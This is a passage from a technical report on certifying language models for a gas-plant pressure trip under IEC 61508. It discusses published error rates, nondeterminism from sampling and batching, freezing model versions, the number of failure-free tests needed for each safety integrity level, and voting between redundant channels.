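| GPT-5.5, failed airline tasks (Princeton) | 0.205; 26 tasks, 5 attempts each | none | 0.3 to SIL 1 | 6.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, easy questions (Kelly and colleagues) | 0.066; 544 questions, 6 answers each | SIL 1 | 0.8 to SIL 2 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5, rule violations in airline tasks (Princeton) | 0.064; 26 tasks, 5 attempts each | SIL 1 | 0.8 to SIL 2 | 5.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B, unsafe commands allowed (Taukoor and colleagues) | 0.030; 33 commands | SIL 1 | 0.5 to SIL 2 | 5.3 |
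| GPT-6.2 Astra, easy questions (Kelly and colleagues) | 0.022; 544 questions, 6 answers each | SIL 1 | 0.3 to SIL 2 | 5.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, dice problem, 24 votes (Kim and colleagues) | 0.019; about 100,000 versions | SIL 1 | 0.3 to SIL 2 | 5.1 |
| o1, cleaned GSM8K (Vendrow and colleagues) | 0.0073; 274 questions | SIL 2 | 0.9 to SIL 3 | 4.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, mathematical and algorithmic questions (Kelly and colleagues) | 0.0010; 160 questions, 6 answers each | SIL 2 | under 0.1 to SIL 3 | 3.8 |
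| gpt-oss-20b, fish problem, 24 votes (Kim and colleagues) | 0.00017; about 100,000 versions | SIL 3 | 0.2 to SIL 4 | 3.0 |

The gaps between the published error rates and the targets are small when failures are counted per demand. Current models reach the numerical target for SIL 1 on easy questions and the one for SIL 2 on some narrow text tasks. A model that makes one decision per overpressure could plausibly stay below the 0.0028 probability of failure allotted to it in the trip. The table doesn't show that any model would, because the rates vary so much between tasks. The highest rate in the table is about 1,200 times the lowest, while the worst of the 18 models on the easy questions made only about 14 times as many errors as the best. An engineer choosing between a better model and a narrower task should probably try narrowing the task first.

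Some safety engineers object to comparing error rates with these targets at all. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that software failures are systematic, so methods made for random hardware failures can't measure an AI system's safety or find the design faults behind its failures. GPT-6.2 Astra's 2% error rate on easy questions supports the claim that failures are systematic, because the model fails on particular questions nearly every time. But how often it fails in real use still depends on how often those questions come up, so a measured error rate is meaningful for the mix of questions used in the test. The rate is better evidence for rejecting a model than for accepting one. An agent that fails a fifth of its tasks is unsuitable whatever the cause, while a model with one error in 960 may have a weakness that the test didn't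 cover.

The published error rates are much further from the hourly limits. At one decision a minute, even the lowest rate in the table is 1,000 times too high for SIL 1. To meet the SIL 1 limit with that rate, a plant could use the model at most about once every 17 hours. With GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 2.2% on easy questions, it could use the model about once every three months. Engineers use the hourly limits for continuous control, which has little in common with a function that acts only about four times a year.

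## Dealing with nondeterminism and changing model versions

A language model may output "close" for an overpressure one day and "hold" for what looks like the same overpressure the next. The software may have drawn a different word at random, the server may have rounded its sums differently, or a technician may have worded the notes differently. Each cause has its own remedy, though people often call all three nondeterminism. Different wording isn't really nondeterminism, because the input has changed.

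| Cause | What differs between the two runs | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The random draw that picks each token | Always taking the most likely token, or reusing a recorded seed |
| Batching | The order in which the computer adds numbers | Routines that always add in the same order |
| Wording | The input | No setting does; engineers can restrict the wording or test many versions of it |

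### Random sampling

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random draw favours likely tokens. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token. Engineers can instead keep the draw random and record its seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices. SGLang, a program for running language models on a server, accepts a seed with each request, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The same input and seed then always give the same draw.

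Temperature zero also changes how often the model is wrong. Suppose that in 99% of real overpressures the model gives "close" a probability of 98%, and that in the other 1% a confusing note lowers this to 40%. With random draws, the PFD is

0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.60 ≈ 0.026

At temperature zero, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) falls to 0.01. The scattered errors disappear, but the model now misses every overpressure with a confusing note, up from six in ten. If confusing notes accompanied 10% of overpressures, temperature zero would be the worse setting, with a PFD of 0.10 against 0.078 at the original setting.

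Recording the seeds lets an engineer repeat any answer exactly, but the model draws the wrong word as often as before, so the PFD stays at 0.026.

### Batching

On most servers, a language model's output can vary between runs even at temperature zero. Computers round the results of their sums, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

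A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to split up the sums depends on the batch size. The same request therefore goes through slightly different arithmetic when the server is busy. If the top two tokens have almost equal scores, this difference can reverse their order, and all the text after that point may change.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The responses included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever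 the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

Thinking Machines Lab traced nondeterminism in a language model's outputs to unpredictable changes in how many other people are using the server. The server's computation is repeatable for any given set of requests. Many engineers had attributed the nondeterminism to parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order.

Later experiments found the same thing. LMSYS ran each of its tests 50 times on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and got up to 18 different outputs in normal operation and one in deterministic mode. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) ran requests on five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and varied the other requests in the batch. With ordinary batching, only 53% of the pairs of runs matched exactly.

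Most of the differences may be harmless changes of phrase, so these counts are not error rates. A test in which the model issues a command to other software is closer to the trip. In such a test, Qi and colleagues report that a change in the batch altered the command for 2 of 188 requests, about 1%. A rate like that would be serious for the trip, where the limit is 1 miss in 360, because if the model gives two different answers to the same overpressure, one of them must be wrong.

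A model's output is more likely to vary between runs when it includes long working. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared a very small model running alone and in a batch of 32. Batching changed 62 of 32,640 token choices, and in every case the two leading tokens had almost equal scores. A one-word answer can therefore change only when its leading tokens are that close, but a long calculation has hundreds of tokens where this could happen. On school maths problems, 53.8% of the written solutions differed somewhere.

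Making outputs repeatable used to slow models down substantially. The batch-invariant routines raised Thinking Machines Lab's running time from 26 to 42 seconds in one test, and LMSYS reported an average slowdown of about 34%. By November 2026, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, had reduced the extra time per token to between 4% and 17%. Another option, calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, eliminated the changes in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test but needed about twice the memory and computing. They also tried training the model to be more decisive, which removed about a third of the changes but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points, making it a poor choice for a trip.

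Engineers who run their own server with the widely used program vLLM can turn on batch invariance with a single setting (vLLM, *Batch Invariance*). Hosted services are less likely to offer it. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that people use deterministic modes mostly for debugging and verification, and that one request that needs such a mode can slow down every other request in its batch.

A plant that runs the model on its own computer, one request at a time, should still check that repeating a request gives the same output, even though no other users' traffic can affect it. On one type of Nvidia processor, Qi and colleagues got different outputs from the same request running alone until they disabled one of the standard routines. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching made no numerical difference to one model when the input was 512 tokens long, but that batches of 8 or 16 produced differences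 in more than half of the steps at 384 tokens. A check at a single input length could therefore miss differences that occur at other lengths.

### Wording

Even a deterministic model may treat "PT in cal" differently from the same note written out in full. Nobody at the plant can predict which form a technician will write, so the resulting failures look random.

The most effective remedy is to have technicians fill in a form instead of writing entries in their own words. They could pick "calibration" from a menu and enter the transmitter's number and the finishing time, and ordinary software could delete the entry when the work ends. But the trip would then hardly need a language model, since a few written rules could probably replace it.

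If the notes have to stay in free text, engineers can test many phrasings of the same situation. TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, advises checking that results stay stable across inputs that a person would put in the same group. One method it lists is metamorphic testing, where a tester rewrites an input in a way that shouldn't change the answer and checks whether the answer changes. This is easier with a repeatable model, because any change in the answer must come from the wording.

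### Does nondeterminism rule out certification?

Nondeterminism is arguably a problem because IEC 61508 relies on careful development and testing of software, and a test is of little use if the software may behave differently the next time it runs. TR 5469 describes rigorously tested behaviour as "ideally deterministic and repeatable".

But the inlet valve also fails at random, and engineers still credit it with a PFD of 0.0088. If one model always gives the wrong answer to the same 1% of overpressures, and another has a 1% chance of error on every overpressure, both have a PFD of 0.01 as long as nobody knows which overpressure will come next. Recording the seeds makes a random model repeatable without changing any of its answers, so it can't make the vessel any safer.

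Deterministic software needs a failure probability too. According to Zhao, an assessor is uncertain about a fixed program because they don't know which inputs make it fail or which inputs will occur.

Still, the two imaginary models differ in ways that matter to an engineer.

| | Repeatable model | Random model |
|---|---|---|
| PFD | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance that a second run repeats an error | 100% | 1% |
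| Runs needed to reproduce a failure | 1 | about 300 for a 95% chance |
| What one correct answer in a test shows | The model will answer that input correctly until something changes | The model will probably answer that input correctly |

Retries help more when a model's errors are random than when they repeat on every attempt. TR 5469 accepts retries as a way for AI to recover from faults and mentions slightly changing the input, which might also help when errors repeat. Real models make both kinds of error. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on easy questions mostly recurred on every attempt, so retrying or voting over repeated runs would correct few of them.

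A repeatable model is easier to investigate and test. After a missed trip, an engineer can run the same input again, see the same error, and remove words from the notes until the cause is clear. This works only if the plant has recorded the complete input, the seed and the versions of all the software.

The comparison with hardware is limited because a language model's 1% error rate holds only for one operational profile, whereas a valve seizes at about the same rate whatever the technician has written. TR 5469 calls extending the statistics of random hardware failures to AI "a relatively novel approach". The difficulty with operational profiles also applies to a model whose outputs are repeatable.

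TR 5469 largely separates determinism from predictability. It notes that AI models are often deterministic but their outputs seem probabilistic, because nobody can guarantee that a model will react properly to every state of a complex environment. This makes tests based on a program's internal structure less effective. TR 5469 therefore describes statistical evaluation, which can give a confidence interval for the error rate on a particular distribution of inputs, but no hard upper bound. The interval is valid only if the test data resemble the data in real use. All of this applies equally to a model that draws its tokens at random.

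Nondeterminism alone is a poor reason to refuse a model credit for risk reduction. A rule against nondeterminism would exclude a model that errs once in a million demands and admit a repeatable one that errs once in ten. Engineers should still make the model repeatable, because doing so has few drawbacks on a dedicated computer and makes the test evidence much easier to use.

### Changes after approval

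A more serious problem is that the model in use may no longer be the one the engineers tested. A supplier that hosts a model can change the weights, its own instructions to the model, the filters that screen requests, or the server software without the plant's operators noticing. For example, a stricter filter might block a message about a possible explosion, which is a dangerous failure if the valve stays open by default.

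The plant can also change the system. Somebody may add a sentence to the model's instructions that fixes one bad answer but spoils others. Many systems use retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input. Revising a maintenance manual then changes the model's input, even though the model is the same.

Even if nobody changes anything in the software, the conditions around it may drift. TR 5469 describes two kinds of drift:

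- Data drift is a change in the inputs. TR 5469's examples include seasonal changes, unforeseen input from operators and a replacement sensor with different electrical characteristics. At the gas plant, a new contractor might bring new abbreviations.
- Concept drift is a change in the right answer to the same input. If inspectors found corrosion and the company lowered the vessel's limit from 12 bar to 10, "hold" at 11 bar would change from a correct answer to a dangerous failure.

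Data drift can be as harmful as a worse model. If technicians at plant A became as slow to clear old calibration notes as those at plant B, the model's PFD would rise tenfold.

### What IEC 61508 requires after a modification

Clause 7.8 of IEC 61508-3 covers changes to software. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors, sets out the requirements, which apply at every SIL:

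1. Somebody submits a request that describes the change, the reasons for it and the hazards it may affect, and an authorised person approves it before work starts.
2. Engineers carry out an impact analysis, which identifies the affected parts of the software and the tests they need.
3. If the change affects functional safety, the work goes back to the appropriate phase of development and continues from there.
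4. A plan names competent staff, specifies the change in detail, and sets out the checks and the extent of revalidation.
5. Engineers check the changed and affected parts again, revalidate the system, and run regression tests to confirm that what worked before still works.
6. They record the request, the analysis, the versions and the results.

Routine updates are not exempt. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* points out a note in IEC 61511 that software "cannot be maintained", only modified. IEC's draft third edition of Part 3 also keeps software modification as clause 7.8.

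A hosted model that its supplier may change without notice can't meet the clause at SIL 1 or any higher level. It fails at the first step, because nobody at the plant can approve a change they don't know about. This is a stronger objection than nondeterminism, and it holds whatever the model's measured error rate.

The impact analysis is the hardest step for a model that the plant does control. An engineer can trace which modules of ordinary software use a changed line of code, but nobody can trace which of a model's answers will change after retraining, so the only safe assumption is that any of them might. The whole system must therefore be revalidated whenever the weights change, with enough demands to demonstrate the failure rate again. A new instruction also requires full revalidation, since every answer depends on it.

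Some changes have a narrower effect. If only one document in the retrieval store has changed, engineers can find the test demands that retrieve it, before or after the change, and repeat those. If a new driver changes only the rounding, they can rerun the stored tests and compare the outputs token by token, provided the model's outputs were repeatable before the change.

TR 5469 says the techniques in clause 7.8 apply to AI and adds that engineers should plan during development for foreseeable changes. They should list the events that might require a change, such as anomalies or "aging of demands", and write a protocol for changing the model. For the trip, the list would include a change to the vessel's pressure limit, a new type of transmitter and the end of a supplier's support for the model.

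### Freezing a version

Freezing a version means fixing everything that can affect the output and allowing changes only through the modification procedure. The 61508 Association (2023) lists what a developer must keep under version control, including ready-made software, test plans and results, and all the tools for building and testing the software. For a language model, engineers would have to fix at least:

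- the weights and the precision of the numbers
- the server software, its drivers and its batch settings
- the type and number of processors
- the temperature or the seeds
- the instruction, the retrieval documents and the filters
- the code that turns the answer into a command to the valve

Batch-invariant routines make a model's output independent of other requests, but Thinking Machines Lab warns that a different processor or software version may still give different numbers. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports the same problem when engineers split a model across a different number of processors. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that using 32-bit numbers nearly eliminated such variation across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and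 batch size. If a plant replaces a failed processor with a newer type, it should treat the repair as a software modification.

A plant can keep its own copy of an open-weight model's files and verify that nobody has altered them, but with a hosted model it can hold only its own settings and documents constant. Even a supplier that promises not to change the weights of a dated version may run them on different servers next year. It will also eventually withdraw that version, while a pressure vessel can stay in service for decades.

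A frozen model stays the same, so last year's test results still describe its answers to the same inputs. But it also keeps its weaknesses, including any that attackers discover later. Even if the model is frozen, technicians may adopt new abbreviations or the company may change the pressure limit. With one overpressure in ten years, missed trips would be far too rare to reveal such drift. Notes and alarms arrive every day, though, so engineers can track how many notes contain unfamiliar terms or refer to finished work, and retest the model when those numbers rise.

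## Showing a failure rate by testing

A model that handles 100 simulated overpressures correctly may still miss 1 real overpressure in 50. A model with that probability of failure on demand (PFD), 0.02, would have a 13% chance of passing all 100 tests. Passing every test is convincing evidence that a model's PFD is below the required limit only when there are so many tests that a model at that limit would almost certainly have failed at least one.

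### Failure-free tests

Suppose the model's true PFD is p and the outcome of each test is independent of the others. The model passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Engineers choose a small probability α of accepting a bad model, usually 5%, and run enough tests to bring (1 − p)^n down to α:

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

A tester can claim with 95% confidence that a model's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is below p if the model passes roughly 3/p tests without a failure.

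| Claim | PFD below | Failure-free tests, 95% confidence | Failure-free tests, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 | 29 | 44 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| The model's share of the pressure trip | 0.0028 | 1,069 | 1,643 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A confidence of 95% means that a model whose failure rate is at or above the limit would pass the test no more than once in 20 attempts on average. If an engineer tries 20 versions of the instruction and keeps the one that passes, that version may have passed by chance, so the result shows very little about its failure rate.

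Good models often fail the test as well. A model with a true PFD of 0.001, well below the limit of 0.0028, passes all 1,069 tests only 34% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, it would need a PFD of about 0.0001, 28 times lower than the limit.

### Hourly limits

For a function in high demand or continuous mode, engineers count hours instead of demands. To show with 95% confidence that the function meets its limit on dangerous failures per hour, they need a failure-free time, in hours, of about 3 divided by that limit.

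| Level | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | The same in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10^5 | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10^6 | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10^7 | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10^8 | 300 million | 34,000 |

In the 2020 mailing-list discussion *What do we know about software reliability?*, Martyn Thomas points out that about 200 days of testing can show a less demanding rate of one failure in 1,000 hours at 99% confidence. That rate is still 100 times the SIL 1 limit.

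Engineers can shorten the wait by running many copies at once. A hundred copies would complete the test hours needed for SIL 1 in about four months. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object that running a million copies for an hour each does not show that one copy will run for two hours. The objection matters less for a language model that starts every call with an empty conversation, but it still applies to the server running it, which might run out of memory after three weeks.

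### After a failure

One failure in 1,069 tests raises the upper limit on the PFD from 0.0028 to about 0.0044. To support a limit of 0.0028, engineers need about 1,690 tests if one fails and about 2,250 if two fail.

Testers have to choose the number of tests and the number of failures they will allow before they start. Suppose they plan 1,069 tests with no failures allowed, see one failure, and only then decide to continue to 1,690 tests with one failure allowed. A model whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, and the probability of accepting it rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

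If the engineers change the instruction to correct the failure, the count goes back to zero. Daniels and Tudor note that running a program for 10,000 hours and repairing ten failures is not the same as running it for 10,000 hours without a failure. A repair can also introduce a new fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure caused by the repair.

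The second round of testing also needs new cases. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 lists independence between training and test data as a way to detect a model that has only adapted to its examples. An engineer who rewrites the instruction until the model passes the old cases has used those cases as training data.

### Test cases that resemble each other

An engineer can't save work by writing about 107 overpressures and rewording each one ten times instead of writing 1,069 different ones. The formula applies only if the tests are independent, and a model that misreads one version of a note will probably misread others too.

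Statisticians describe the resemblance with a correlation ρ. At ρ = 0, a failure on one wording says nothing about the next, and at ρ = 1 the model passes or fails all the wordings of a case together. With m wordings per case, the number of tests has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Ten wordings with a correlation of 0.5 give a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The trip then needs about 5,880 tests, made up of 588 cases with ten wordings each. That is fewer cases to write than the 1,069 needed without rewording, but adding more wordings soon makes little difference, because at this correlation one case never counts for more than two independent tests.

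For rare failures, the factor is close to the worst that a given correlation allows. The harder problem is that nobody knows the correlation, and if the model passes every test, the results can't show how its failures would cluster. GPT-6.2 Astra's wrong answers to easy questions mostly recurred on every attempt, so the correlation is probably close to 1 when the same question is repeated word for word. The safe choice is to count each case once, however many wordings the engineers try.

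Test cases can also be related in less obvious ways, such as sharing a user, an incident or a set of retrieved documents. Zhao recommends recording these links so that the analysis can allow for them. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit their method to tasks that each start in a new session, because memory of earlier tasks would make the outcomes depend on one another.

### Rare situations and prior beliefs

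Importance sampling is a way to learn more about rare situations from the same number of tests. Engineers test a rare situation more often than it occurs and then give each result less weight. At plant B, an old calibration note is in the log in 2% of overpressures, so 1,000 tests that followed the operational profile would include only about 20 with such a note. Suppose the engineers run 500 tests with the note and 500 without. The model misses 30 of the first group and none of the second. The estimated PFD is

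0.02 × (30 / 500) + 0.98 × (0 / 500) = 0.0012

This measures the effect of the note much more precisely than 20 tests would. But it leaves the engineers only 500 tests for everything else, and 500 tests without a failure support an upper limit no lower than 0.006 on the failure rate. Importance sampling helps when engineers know where a model is weak, but it leaves them with less evidence about weaknesses they haven't thought of.

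TR 5469 recommends including improbable but serious events in tests in proportion to their risk instead of their probability. This is sensible for finding faults, but the resulting error rate is not a probability of failure on demand (PFD) unless the results are weighted by the probability of each event.

Engineers can also use Bayesian inference to take account of what they believed about the model before the test. They express this belief as a probability distribution over possible PFDs, called a prior, and update it with the results. Few people can honestly specify a whole distribution, so in conservative Bayesian inference engineers state only one or two beliefs, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends this approach to tests that may not be independent.

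Suppose an assessor is 90% sure before testing that the model's PFD is 0.0001 or better. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of the probability lies just above the limit of 0.0028. About 280 tests without a failure are then enough for 95% confidence, compared with 1,069 from the formula. If the assessor is only 50% sure, the number is about 1,090, so this prior belief doesn't reduce the testing needed.

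Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its past projects. For an observer with no other information, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2), so justifying a figure like 90% this way would take eight successes out of eight. Somebody would have had to establish that the PFD was 0.0001 or better in each of those projects, and the new project would have to resemble them closely. No such record exists for language models in pressure trips.

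### The limits of testing

Two papers from 1993 describe the limits of testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), who worked at NASA, consider aircraft systems whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. That is one failure in about 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies on test at once, engineers would wait 114 years on average for a single failure. Butler and Finelli conclude that testing cannot establish failure rates this low.

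Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with a different argument. If software has run for some time without failing, and an observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for that long again without failing is 50%. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore has to see the software run for a billion hours without failing first.

Repairing faults and extrapolating the improvement doesn't close the gap. Littlewood and Strigini analyse failure data from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the estimated mean time between failures was 289 units, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimate was 1,054 units, and testing had taken 70 times that long. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves reliability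 less.

These results concern very strict targets. Butler and Finelli call a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in 10 million hours, which is the SIL 3 limit for continuous operation. A pressure trip in low demand mode takes less time to test, because engineers don't have to wait for real demands. Butler and Finelli calculate the testing time for a system whose inputs each take a tenth of a second to test. Showing a rate of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions would take over a million years if the system receives ten inputs a second in service, but only 16 days if it receives one a month.

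This approach worked for the primary protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The software-based system needed a PFD no worse than 0.001 and had a separate hard-wired system as a backup. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) reports that engineers eventually demonstrated the required PFD with high confidence by statistical testing.

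### The statistical annex and field experience

Annex D of IEC 61508-7 applies the same mathematics to existing software with a record of use, which engineers call "proven in use" software. The annex is guidance and contains no requirements. A general-purpose language model exists before a plant adopts it, so the annex seems a natural way to show its failure rate.

Its table, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, lists 300 failure-free demands for SIL 1 at 95% confidence, 3,000 for SIL 2, 30,000 for SIL 3 and 300,000 for SIL 4. These numbers are ten times those from the formula because the annex uses the stricter end of each band, such as 0.01 for SIL 1. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, use the upper limit of each band and get 30, 300, 3,000 and 30,000. An assessor with a specific target, such as 0.0028, should calculate the number of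 demands directly.

Daniels and Tudor's table lists SIL 1 in continuous mode as requiring 3 million hours of testing at 95% confidence but only 460,000 at 99%. Higher confidence can't take less time, so the 99% figure should presumably be 4.6 million.

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper because developers were collecting hours of operation and reading a SIL off the table. They list conditions that the record has to meet first:

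- The outcome of each demand is independent of earlier ones, and the probability of failure stays constant.
- Future inputs have the same distribution as the recorded ones.
- Somebody detected and recorded every failure.
- The software starts each run from a known state, and its output depends only on the input.
- Nothing unnoticed in the surroundings affected the results.

They illustrate the second condition with software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The records don't contain that combination, because nobody used the mode in normal operation. If the combination occasionally occurs in the new application, the software will fail each time, even though the old and new inputs are otherwise identical. For the last condition, they describe a program whose developer was sure that it didn't depend on satellite navigation. Assessors switched on a GPS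 jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

A language model can meet some of these conditions. An empty conversation gives it a known starting state. Random sampling violates the fourth condition as written, but this has little effect on the validity of the statistics, because a fresh random draw for each demand keeps the outcomes independent and the probability of failure constant.

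Experience from general use doesn't meet the other conditions. People ask popular models a huge number of questions every day, but hardly any concern overpressure in a gas vessel. Users overlook many wrong answers and report few of those they notice, and the supplier may have changed the model in the meantime. This experience can't support any figure for the trip, however many calls it covers.

Experience with the same frozen model on similar vessels would be relevant but slow to build up. A company with 30 such vessels, each with one overpressure in ten years, would have three a year. It would reach the 29 demands needed for SIL 1 after about ten years and the 299 needed for SIL 2 after a century. Evidence against the claimed PFD could come much sooner. If the model's PFD were 0.0028, the chance of a miss in the first ten overpressures would be under 3%, so one miss that early would be a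 strong reason to withdraw the claim.

TR 5469 recommends using a system's own incident statistics as continuing evidence of safety and adding reported incidents to the test cases. For the trip, near misses would be the most useful source. Real notes and alarm logs from days when the pressure came close to 12 bar would improve the test set even if the model answered correctly.

The third edition of IEC 61508 revises Annex D, and IEC's register entry for Part 7 lists new wording, explanations and examples on "proven in use". In the mailing-list discussion *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, one of the two writers of the 2015 paper called the existing annex "messy and incoherent".

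### What cheap runs change

Each test of the trip's model takes at most 50 seconds, the deadline for a response, so one computer could run 1,069 tests in under 15 hours and the 29,956 needed for SIL 4 in less than three weeks. The time needed to run the software, which was the main issue in the 1993 debate, hardly matters here.

Butler and Finelli warned that someone must also judge whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program. A simulator solves this for a trip that answers "close" or "hold", because the true pressure is known, but the simulator must then be validated too. TR 5469 says to check whether it suits the purpose, whether it can reveal faults, whether its code is correct, and how closely its results match the real world. It also mentions comparing the system with another implementation when nobody can supply the right answers. The comparison is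 weak if both were trained on the same data, since that data may not include the situation that matters.

The profile of real emergencies is the bigger obstacle. Let δ be the share of real overpressures that differ from everything in the test set. The model might fail on all of them, so the tests support only

PFD ≤ p + δ

where p is the limit shown by the tests. If δ is 0.003, the total exceeds 0.0028 even after a million clean tests.

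Engineers can estimate δ only from real events, and the same formula applies. To show at 95% confidence that fewer than 0.28% of overpressures are of a new kind, they would need records of 1,069 overpressures that all fit the kinds in the test set. A vessel with one overpressure every ten years would have to operate for more than 10,000 years to produce that many. Engineers could ask a language model to write thousands of realistic notes, but those notes would reflect the model's writing patterns, which may differ from how technicians write.

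The number of well-documented overpressures roughly limits what testing can show for free-text inputs. Checking the profile for a PFD of 0.1 would take a few dozen, which a large company might have. A PFD of 0.01 would take several hundred, which an industry might have if it pooled its records, and a PFD of 0.001 would take thousands. Replacing free text with a menu of entries would help more than running extra tests, because engineers could then test all the combinations that matter.

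### The dispute over failure rates for software

Safety engineers disagree about whether to assign software a failure rate at all. Some think trust in software should come from how it is developed. Khlaaf calls this "production excellence", in which developers use more rigorous techniques for stricter safety levels. The aviation standard DO-178C takes this approach and warns that developing software to one of its levels does not give the software a failure rate.

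Daniels and Tudor defend that position with the record of aviation. There were 27,012 commercial jets in service when they wrote. They report that nobody has attributed a hull loss (the destruction of an aircraft, or damage beyond repair) in passenger service to software that was developed to the standard but failed to meet its requirements. In the accidents that did involve software, the requirements were unsafe. When an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, for example, the software delayed the reverse thrust because it was required to wait for weight on both main wheels. The software would have passed a test against that requirement. Daniels and Tudor recommend formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, and Tudor's company sells a tool for this.

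They also argue that past success can mislead. A program with a counter that overflows at 65,536 works 65,535 times and then fails. A program that can't handle 29 February may run for four years, or 35,040 hours, before anyone finds out. In the mailing-list discussion on the annex, Tudor wanted the whole subject removed from the standard.

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that neither example is a proper statistical test. Engineers have to reset the counter before each trial, and the date is an input that the test should have sampled. Ladkin also points out that British nuclear regulations require statistical evaluation of emergency systems. Littlewood and Strigini add in their 2022 letter that thirty years of safe flying is itself statistical evidence. To use it as proof that the development standard works, Daniels and Tudor would have to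 show that most systems achieved the required failure rate and that following the standard was the reason.

The replies are correct, but they depend on engineers knowing which inputs and which parts of the system's state matter. A programmer who forgot leap years when writing the program may forget them again when writing the tests. Similarly, an unusual abbreviation could cause a language model to fail, and no line of code would reveal this.

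Ashmore (2014), of the British defence laboratory Dstl, takes a position between the two in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. The paper shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one useful case, but Ashmore doubts that this is practical in every such case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validation at SIL 4, according to Daniels and Tudor, but does not require developers to demonstrate that the software meets its share of the target. Ladkin and Littlewood find this odd and know of very few projects that have demonstrated it.

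Learned components change the argument because the main alternative to statistics is largely unavailable for them. Khlaaf, who opposes treating software failures as random, accepts that static analysis, formal proof and comprehensive testing don't carry over to machine learning. A model's design determines how it learns, but "not what it will learn". A proof also needs a specification, and a general-purpose model has none for this task.

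TR 5469 uses both kinds of evidence. It describes two approaches. One, which it considers more difficult, extracts understandable rules from the model, and the other assesses how people built the model and chose its data. Where proof is impossible, it derives an acceptable failure rate from the target for the whole system, then uses that rate and the chosen confidence level to set the size of the test set. It also says engineers should consider such statistics when justifying class II and class III components, so statistical testing can form part of the safety case for a language model, but not all of it.

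Measured failures are the best evidence available for a learned component, as the supporters of statistics say, but they aren't sufficient. With ordinary protection software, a reviewer who has read the code has some reason to expect it to behave on untested inputs as it did on tested ones, so careful development covers part of the gap that δ describes. The engineers at the gas plant have no comparable reason with a general-purpose model, so they have to assume that it may fail on any kind of overpressure they didn't test.

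## Adding repeated runs, several models or an independent checker

When one component isn't dependable enough, engineers often install several. A plant might fit three pressure transmitters and trip when any two read high, so that one frozen transmitter does no harm. Engineers could do the same with language models by asking one model three times, asking three different models, or adding a simpler device that can close the valve by itself. Each separate run, model or device is called a channel. How much extra channels help depends mostly on whether they fail on the same overpressures.

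### Voting

Suppose each of three channels misses 1% of real overpressures, and the valve closes when at least two of them answer "close". The vote fails only if two or more channels miss. If they fail independently, the probability of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

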